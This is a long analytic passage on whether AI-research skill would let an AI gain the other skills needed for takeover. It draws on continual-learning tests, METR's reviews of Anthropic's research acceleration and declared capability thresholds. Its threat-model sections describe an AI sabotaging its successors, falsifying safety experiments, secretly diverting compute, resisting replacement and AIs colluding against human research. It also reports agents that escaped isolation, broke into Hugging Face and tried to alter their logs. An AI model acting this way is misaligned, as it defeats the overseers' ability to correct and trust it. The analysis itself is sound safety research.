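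Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI can handle most of what makes takeover skills hard to learn. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games also respond immediately to every action, have no opponents who lie, resent past treatment or alert the police, and don't require players to remember a game from a month earlier.

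Practice on similar games could also have raised the score. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. The private games in the new test are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such practice harder but not impossible.

### Learning that lasts

A takeover would require an AI to keep what it learned. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience, including experience after release. Today's leading models mostly lack it, because developers freeze the models' weights before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually looking up stored notes.

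In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that this severely limits today's models. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, a method that would teach no one to play. He argues that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context and learn from small failures, while a model loses most of what it has learned once a session ends.

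AI researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was much less optimistic, pointing out that people still have to prepare the data models learn from.

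Tests from late 2026 suggest that the problem remains unsolved, at least in publicly available systems. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels that build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the series. These figures don't measure learning alone, because an agent may fail an assignment that would have been too hard for it anyway.

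*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) isolated it better by comparing each system with a copy whose memory was wiped before every puzzle. The systems repeatedly saw new versions of 25 kinds of puzzle, then faced 100 puzzles of unfamiliar kinds. Agents that kept notes but had frozen weights usually gained little on the recurring kinds. Several models improved a great deal when the researchers told them exactly what to save and how to reuse it. But none of these agents became measurably better at the unfamiliar puzzles.

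Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained a small model to imitate a stronger one between puzzles, which cut the hints it used and the wrong answers it gave on unfamiliar puzzles by 29%. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, and most of the experiments used fairly small models on the easiest edition of the puzzles. Still, the result makes the two candidates less distinct, because a fast learner may also need chips and a training pipeline if lasting general improvement requires changing the weights.

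Direct editing of weights could eventually remove that need. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that changed some of its own 27 billion weights without a training run. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In separate work, Astra edited 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights, which raised that model's score on another mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The self-editing result covers one family of models and one subject, and the newspaper found no independent replication. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thought Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

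### Whether one ability brings the other

A general learner could learn AI research if the subject falls within its range and it has chips to practise on. It is less certain that an AI skilled at AI research could build a fast learner, because it would have to solve continual learning, and human researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 without fully solving it. Until it solved continual learning, the AI might be slow to learn anything except the research its developers had trained it to do.

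In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (2025), Patel gives a reason to doubt that such a system will come soon. He notes that companies spend heavily on training models in particular skills, such as using a web browser. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level general AI isn't close if they won't. But companies might be able to train models in AI research in advance too, and those models could then help invent learning on the job. Heavy spending on specialised training is therefore compatible with rapid progress.

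*Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning abilities in five tiers, each requiring the ones below it, and places independent research above learning in unfamiliar fields. This ordering is part of the definition, so it isn't evidence that a real system must learn quickly before it can do research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more direct test that gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks and measures how earlier tasks affect their later work.

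### What human history supports

Bostrom attributed humanity's dominance to mental abilities modestly greater than those of other animals. People made clothes, controlled fire and settled most of the planet long before anyone did science, and they invented farming and writing without redesigning their brains. This is the best evidence that general learning can produce many powerful skills without anything like AI research.

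The human case is weaker evidence for the importance of learning speed. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that changes in human intelligence cannot explain the huge growth in human abilities over the past 20,000 years, and that this growth came from knowledge accumulated across generations. Another asked why general intelligence should get any credit, since the decisive change may have been a better way of storing and communicating information. The early spread of humans across the planet suggests that adaptability mattered too, but most of humanity's present power came much later.

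An AI would start with much of that accumulated knowledge, because its training data includes so much of what people have written. It could also share what it learned by copying files. But when Lenton and colleagues gave a small model a stronger model's notes, the small model usually gained almost nothing, whereas training it to imitate the stronger model's moves helped a lot. Written notes may therefore be a poor way for AI systems to pass on skill, at least to weak models.

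Human history is also a poor guide to how much time an AI would have for a takeover. People had tens of thousands of years to become dominant, and no other species could study their methods and organise against them. An AI would have far less time, and its opponents could do both.

### Too few chances to practise

Even a very fast learner needs something to learn from, and some parts of a takeover offer almost no practice. An AI might get one chance to talk a particular official into giving it access to a secure system. If it would need five attempts to learn how, its speed doesn't help, and failing the first one may end the whole takeover attempt.

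The usual reply is that an AI could practise on something similar. Companies that deploy an AI in sales or customer support give it thousands of conversations a day, and what it learns about customers may carry over to officials. Many copies could work in different jobs and pool their experience. Patel argues that a model able to do this would in effect be learning every job at once, and might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms.

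This reply is convincing for skills an AI would practise in ordinary work, such as negotiation and programming. It is less convincing for hiding from overseers or seizing control of institutions, where an AI would have to transfer what it learned to situations it had never practised. In the Continual-ARC experiments, agents with frozen weights showed no measurable transfer of this kind. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is better evidence that a strong model could adapt, but a failed move in a game doesn't alert overseers the way a failed takeover attempt could.

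Learning on the job would also make safety tests go out of date. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, as Transformer reports, that tests from before a model's release may no longer be valid if it keeps learning afterwards. A company knows to test again when it trains a new model, but it would have no obvious time to retest a deployed model that learned a little from every conversation.

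## What skill at AI research does not supply

An AI that could build or learn any skill would still need chips to run on and some way to affect the world outside the computer. If it worked through successors, they would also need to share its goals. The last premise of the argument for a master capability is that the AI lacks only skill. This is true only if skill at AI research provides these things or makes them unnecessary.

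### Chips and permission to use them

Every large collection of AI chips has an owner. An AI that wants to train a successor has to get the owner's permission, deceive the owner, or find the money to rent chips from someone else. Skill at AI research helps, because more efficient methods need fewer chips, but training still requires some.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) includes computing power in its definition of a dangerous level of research ability. An AI crosses the threshold if it can give itself or another AI the ability to cause a catastrophe within about a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. It must also use less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. The upper end of that range is far more than an escaped AI could plausibly rent unnoticed.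 A system could therefore cross the threshold but be dangerous only while controlled by, or working inside, a large company or government.

Some research needs much less computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers. An AI that secretly diverted one ten-thousandth of that capacity could run very roughly 2,000 of them to write code, look for security flaws or make plans. A large training run is harder to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A shortage of chips is therefore a serious obstacle to gaining any skill that requires a big new model, but only a minor one to work that needs little more than thought and small experiments.

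### An AI that already works in the laboratory

An AI that does a company's research already has much of what an outsider would have to steal. It can read and change the company's code, run experiments on its chips, and help train and test the next model. A list of takeover steps that assumes the AI is an outsider would include breaking into the company and obtaining computing power, but this AI may not need to do either.

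The AI can skip these steps because of its position, and a mediocre researcher with the same permissions could skip them too. Skill still matters indirectly, because companies have a reason to give the most access to the systems that do the most useful work, and may find it hard to take that access back. Clymer and colleagues define another threshold as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A company past that point would lose a lot of productivity if it switched its agents off on a mere suspicion.

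Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice and fix problems. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliable overseers of other AI systems. A misaligned AI could then "poison" the development of its successors. Clymer and colleagues give examples of sabotage, such as tampering with training data, falsifying the results of safety experiments and failing to report bad behaviour in other models. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* describes a possible outcome in which a misaligned system can resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

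All this weakens the argument that a model is safe because it lacks stealth. A model that helps produce the evidence its overseers read needs much less skill at deception than one whose overseers investigate independently.

An AI working inside a laboratory still faces limits. It may see little of the code beyond the piece it works on, each new copy may start without any memory of a plan, and other models and people may check its work. The AI could spoil a safety experiment just by introducing an error, but building a loyal successor would be harder, because it would have to give that successor particular goals, which human researchers don't yet know how to do reliably.

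### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Most accounts of self-improvement assume that an AI would try to become more capable, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, comes to the opposite conclusion. If a smarter AI with different goals threatens people, he argues, it also threatens the AI that builds it. (Salib, a law professor, allows readers to treat words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.)

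Passing goals on to a successor is harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI was trained with a reward for making paper clips, and it now wants to train a better paper clip maker. It could reuse the same reward, but if that reward counts only the paper clips each system makes itself, the two systems will compete for metal. Counting their paper clips together would avoid this, but the first AI may not have learned to value paper clips. If it practised by bending wire, it may value the bending instead. The successor might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The first AI would then regard the successor as a failure, even though it scores better on the reward.

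Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have seen it in experiments. In one that Salib describes, an AI received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and its training always provided more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. An AI that wanted to pass on its real values would face the same difficulty as people who try to align AI, because it would first have to find those values among billions of weights.

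Salib thinks an AI would most likely gain three abilities in this order: seeing the danger in a more capable AI, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. An AI that understands enough to improve itself must already understand that another system could have different goals, and there are many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable, aligned one. GPT-4, for example, could explain the danger although it did not seem very good at AI research. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, the AI would have no reason to avoid improving itself, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

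If this is right, a misaligned AI has a reason to avoid both compounding and any conversion that might change its goals. The forum post *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* raises the same possibility ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement). Anyone who expects AI to be misaligned because alignment is very hard should also expect AI to have trouble aligning its successors.

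An AI could avoid much of this danger by choosing modest improvements. It could run faster, keep better notes or train narrow models as tools, and it could save backups. Salib accepts that better hardware would be relatively safe for the AI, but says getting it might involve something as conspicuous as building a chip factory. He is more doubtful about extra copies, because a copy whose goal refers to itself would be a rival.

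Some of the skills that a takeover requires might need only modest improvements. An AI that is bad at hacking might train a narrow tool that finds security flaws and has no long-term plans. A model that could manipulate officials for months would be riskier for the AI to build, because that model would have to make plans and understand its own situation. Fear of disloyal successors should therefore slow an AI down more when it tries to gain skill at persuasion or strategy than when it tries to gain skill at hacking.

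The AI could also improve itself in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems doing alignment research for people might begin by building a slightly more capable successor that is still trustworthy. A misaligned AI could try the same for its own purposes, but the risk of losing its goals accumulates with each generation. In the earlier example, a hundredfold gain took 49 generations of 10% each. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that all 49 do so is about 61%, and it falls to about 8% if the chance per generation is 95%.

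An AI that expects to lose anyway may accept poor odds that a successor will share its goals. Suppose it has a 10% chance of achieving those goals if it does nothing, because its developer will soon replace it. If a successor has a 30% chance of sharing the goals, and would then have a 50% chance of achieving them, building the successor raises the chance to 15%. People make much the same calculation when they race to build an AI they may not be able to control, for fear that a rival will build one first.

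Companies can also assign AI research to their systems whether or not the systems would choose to do it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AI systems should decline such work, but a company could retrain a model that refused or use a different one.

Salib acknowledges that people might push AI to superhuman levels without waiting for it to improve itself. He suggests that AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, even by sabotaging human research. They might find cooperation easier than people do, because there could be very few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code. This argument seems optimistic if several companies reach this level at about the same time, and inspecting code reveals little about goals spread across billions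 of weights.

Salib's argument is therefore strongest when the AI can choose whether to improve itself. It gives a misaligned AI a reason not to start improving itself in secret, but it doesn't stop a company from using that AI to build a more capable model, which might be misaligned in some new way. People would then be no safer, even though the first AI had failed to preserve its goals. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* predicts that automation will speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment, which makes this more worrying.

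### Research without a self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether any single AI has to have the resulting skills. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that automated AI research could be a collection of services. One service might propose designs, another might run experiments and a third might test the results, each with a limited task and budget. Better services would help build better services, so the technology as a whole would keep improving without any individual system improving itself.

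Drexler's later essay *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* also treats automated research as something that people direct. Drexler expects automation to make difficult projects much easier, so the important question becomes what to build first. His examples include whether to develop methods for understanding AI before more capable AI, and methods for steering AI before autonomy.

If research works like this, the conversion premise is true of the company but need not be true of any AI system in it. The company can use its services to build a persuasive model or a hacking model, but the service that designs experiments doesn't gain either skill. For an AI to take over, some system would first have to gain control of the others. But the people who direct the services would already have something close to a master capability. Drexler's arrangement might make a takeover by AI less likely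 but do little to prevent one by a small group of people.

It would also remove the restraint Salib hopes for, because a service with no goals of its own has no reason to refuse. Salib says his argument doesn't cover narrow systems that lack any picture of their own goals, and he considers it a serious danger that people might use them to improve AI.

Companies may not keep to this design. Competition favours agents that can complete whole projects, because they save their owners the trouble of dividing up the work. Chan and colleagues report that staff at leading companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems. The services may also be less separate than they look, because several may be copies of the same model with the same hidden aims. Copies can cooperate even when their developer intends to keep them apart, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform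 Hugging Face in July 2026.

In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler notes that today's agents coordinate through text, which people can read, and he expects much tighter links, in which models exchange their internal representations directly. This gives critics another reason for concern, because if people can't read what passes between the services, they will find it harder to tell whether the services are still doing separate jobs or have begun to act as one system.

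Whether any AI in such a company has a master capability therefore depends on how the company connects its systems and what it allows each to do.

### Intelligence and power

Even an AI with every skill on Bostrom's list would have to act in a world that people control. Bostrom thought this would be a small obstacle, because a superintelligence could use its intelligence to get people and machines to act for it. In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, for instance, a DNA supplier and a gullible helper do all the physical work.

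Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replies that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power, a point he illustrates by comparing an elephant with a mouse. He also thinks Bostrom overstates the importance of speed. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower machine can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. He also objects that Bostrom's superintelligence seems able to easily outwit the combined efforts of eight billion people.

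The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI says Bostrom claims that the AI would have a decisive advantage, not that it would be omnipotent, and notes that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has limits. It also argues that saving time is what would make a fast AI dangerous. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, and about 2,700 years in a day. MIRI compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want.

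That comparison assumes too much, because a traveller who brings modern technology already has the physical means to use what they know. A traveller with only modern knowledge would have to find ore, build furnaces and persuade the locals to help, and faster thinking would shorten only part of that work. MIRI similarly concedes that if a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking, which would make the AI easier to monitor and regulate.

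MIRI's better answer to the elephant example is that evolution could not easily have produced some of the advantages open to a machine, such as a millionfold gain in speed, so comparing two animals reveals little about the gap between AI and people. This removes one reason to doubt that more intelligence brings more power, but it doesn't show how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring.

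Skill at AI research can't determine the outcome alone, because much depends on which systems the AI can reach. The same AI would be much more powerful in a country that had put AI in charge of its power grid than in one that hadn't. Davis recommended that ordinary, well-understood programs control the power grid and nuclear weapons, and that any machine with a tendency towards self-preservation have an off switch it can't block. He thought this would be very easy, since people build the machines, but it becomes harder once AI helps to design them or copies of a model run in several data centres.

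### Steps that disappear and steps that remain

The table applies these considerations, and the earlier ones about waiting time, to an AI that is very good at AI research.

| Step in a takeover | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Become a better AI researcher | Largely disappears if the AI has enough chips |
| Learn to hack | Mostly disappears, because practice is quick |
| Learn persuasion, strategy or biology | Remains, but may take less time |
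| Obtain code, weights and chips | Largely disappears for an AI with broad access inside a leading company, remains for any other |
| Hide preparations | Remains, but is easier if the AI helps to oversee itself |
| Build successors that share its goals | Remains, unless modest improvements are enough |
| Gain control of institutions and physical equipment | Remains, unless people hand over control |
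| Keep chips and power stations running without people | Remains |

Of the items in the table, a developer has the most direct influence over access to code, weights and chips. If a company keeps its research models away from the weights and requires a person to approve every large training run, an AI with the same research ability would have the additional step of obtaining these things.

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a person approved hundreds of training runs a day without understanding them, the AI would be almost as free to make these improvements as it would be without the approval requirement.

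## How much AI research is automated, and which dangerous skills came first

AI systems now do much of the research work at the companies that build them, but they do some parts far better than others. AI research ability consists of many skills, which may develop at different times, so it is harder to say whether it came before or after other dangerous skills, such as hacking.

### The parts of a research project

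Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at physics. Somebody has to choose that goal and a method, write the code, get the experiments to work, and judge whether higher scores mean the model has learned physics or has just seen the test questions before. Somebody also has to decide when to abandon an idea and when a result justifies a bigger experiment.

Automation has gone furthest in coding. According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Some research staff at leading companies no longer write any code themselves.

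AI systems are less reliable at getting experiments to work. In 2023, the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds. The best systems can now complete some that take hours or days, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in that time.

Judging results seems harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT‑5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents evidently treated their work as finished when an expert thought it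 wasn't.

The evidence suggests that AI is better at choosing what to try than one might expect. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. AI systems have also found better solutions than people to one problem in AI safety. An automated pipeline produced ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.

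Picking the best of several proposed ideas is a different skill from coming up with a good one or deciding which question matters. But if the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, as two of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought, the division of labor in which AI does the engineering and people supply the research taste may not last long.

The unevenness also affects which other skills an AI could produce. An AI that codes well but judges results badly could still train a model to hack, but would have much more trouble training one for strategy or long-term persuasion, where success is harder to recognise. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. An AI that depends on other AI systems for its research would have to catch this too.

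### Shares of the work

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with Claude doing the work and people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge who led a piece of work. A misaligned model might also have a reason to understate its share.

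With only two figures, it is hard to say where the trend is heading. If the share keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will approach 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technology often does, the same two figures imply about 92% by February 2027. The last tasks may also be much harder than the first ones, in which case both projections are too fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that falls between them, with Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

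The share of research that is automated doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, while people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent time checking Claude's work, or if Claude mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

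A company can count a task as a success even if the AI needed a little help from a person. A misaligned AI doing research in secret can't ask for that help, so it may fail at the same task. Suppose an agent needs help on half its tasks, and a secret project requires it to complete five such tasks. If the need for help is independent across tasks, the agent has about a 3% chance of finishing the project alone. Measures of how much AI helps a company can therefore rise a long way before an AI could do much research on its own.

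### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, works out what this implies about researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything they do to get the same benefit without AI.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI has not helped with the other half. Their output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else they do, so eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

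Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research less than 2.8 times as fast. In Kwa's rough formula, the pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' productivity if computing power stays the same, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful. In an earlier trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they were allowed to use AI. Researchers also use AI to write code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. The table applies Kwa's formulas under three assumptions about the new code.

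| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times |
| The same job takes 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 times |
| The same job takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times |

The figure of 1.83 is Kwa's tentative estimate from the trial. The last row follows an objection from a colleague at METR, who thought no single measure could settle the matter. Kwa still considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, partly because AI probably helps with work other than coding, and puts the central estimate at about 2.5.

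The result depends surprisingly little on whether code can substitute for other work, because two effects roughly cancel out. If it can, researchers will have moved most of their time to coding, so each hour of coding need not have become eight times as productive. If it mostly can't, they will have moved their time to other work, and each hour of coding must have become far more than eight times as productive to account for all the code.

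If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code, because researchers who used to spend half their time on other work could at most double that work. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code adds little. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which favours the first explanation. But they may write more code because it has become more enjoyable, or because their managers track how much they write.

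Asking people how much AI helps them has other problems. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work, rather than its speed. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in minutes instead of days, but if the display is only slightly useful, the gain in speed is huge and the gain in value is small. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that. Kwa recalls an earlier METR study in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

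Anthropic staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Kwa's formula, a twelvefold uplift would make research nearly four times as fast, which is more than anyone has measured. Either the staff overestimate the gain, or something other than their productivity limits the pace of research more than the formula assumes.

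### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR check several of its claims about automated research. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May that the report's evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

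METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's case depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. Its most important criticism for takeover arguments was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it, since a company that waits for full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

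Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress by August. The private version of the same report gave a less certain assessment, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

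METR calculated the factor as 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

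The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

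This estimate draws partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

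METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, that suggests it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted.

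Anthropic required METR to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged this drawback but said publishing the details would show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement about one of the most important figures in the debate.

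METR found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes the findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That is possible, but most of the gains METR found came from AI assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

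A doubled pace would still be too slow for the AI in the earlier invented case, which has six months to gain a missing skill. Also, the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. METR warns that this could make the index overstate the acceleration, but adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A doubling on the index therefore doesn't show how fast AI is improving at strategy or at winning people's trust.

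### Dates of the declared thresholds

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI declared that a model had reached its top threshold for hacking, and Anthropic declared that it had met one for AI research.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Treats GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High in hacking ability, as a precaution |
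| 9 June | Anthropic | Judges that Mythos 5 has not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its top level, in hacking ability |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Judges that Mythos 5.2 does not itself meet the AI research threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Declares the AI research threshold met |

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it declared the threshold met. The two decisions are compatible because the threshold is about the company's rate of progress, and Anthropic based the declaration on its overall pace and what it expects from future models. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner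 found no separate announcement of the declaration.

A company has good reason to decide on the basis of expectations, because test scores rise only after the research that produced them is finished. If it waits for the scores, it will always be late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't verify a forecast they haven't seen. METR found roughly a doubling in the data up to October, and its report provides some independent support. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

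A model would also meet the same threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be able to soon. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. This adds directly to the time between generations, though Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

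### Whether hacking came first

OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for hacking ten weeks before Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met. The two companies chose their thresholds separately, and nobody has shown that the thresholds represent similar levels of danger, so the ten-week gap doesn't establish that hacking became dangerous first.

The declared dates alone can't settle which skill came first, because the order also depends on which version of the research threshold is used and when it was actually crossed. METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly seven weeks before Astra's rating, in which case AI research came first. If the threshold is instead a model that could replace the whole research staff, hacking came first and no model has reached the research threshold yet.

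Comparing the two skills within one company removes part of the problem. In the first week of September, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for hacking and said its research system worked as an intern under human direction. These judgements suggest that OpenAI's systems were further along in hacking than in AI research. But "intern" is a milestone OpenAI set for itself, not a safety rating, so even this comparison uses two different scales.

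In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on hacking tests, supposedly isolated from one another. Agents coordinated, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and obtained private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

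AI agents were breaking into outside organisations on their own in July, but at the end of November Amodei said that models still couldn't build a successor on their own. This comparison doesn't depend on where any company set its thresholds. It is good evidence that hacking caused real harm before any AI had the kind of research ability a takeover argument requires, which is ability the AI uses for its own purposes rather than as part of a company's workforce.

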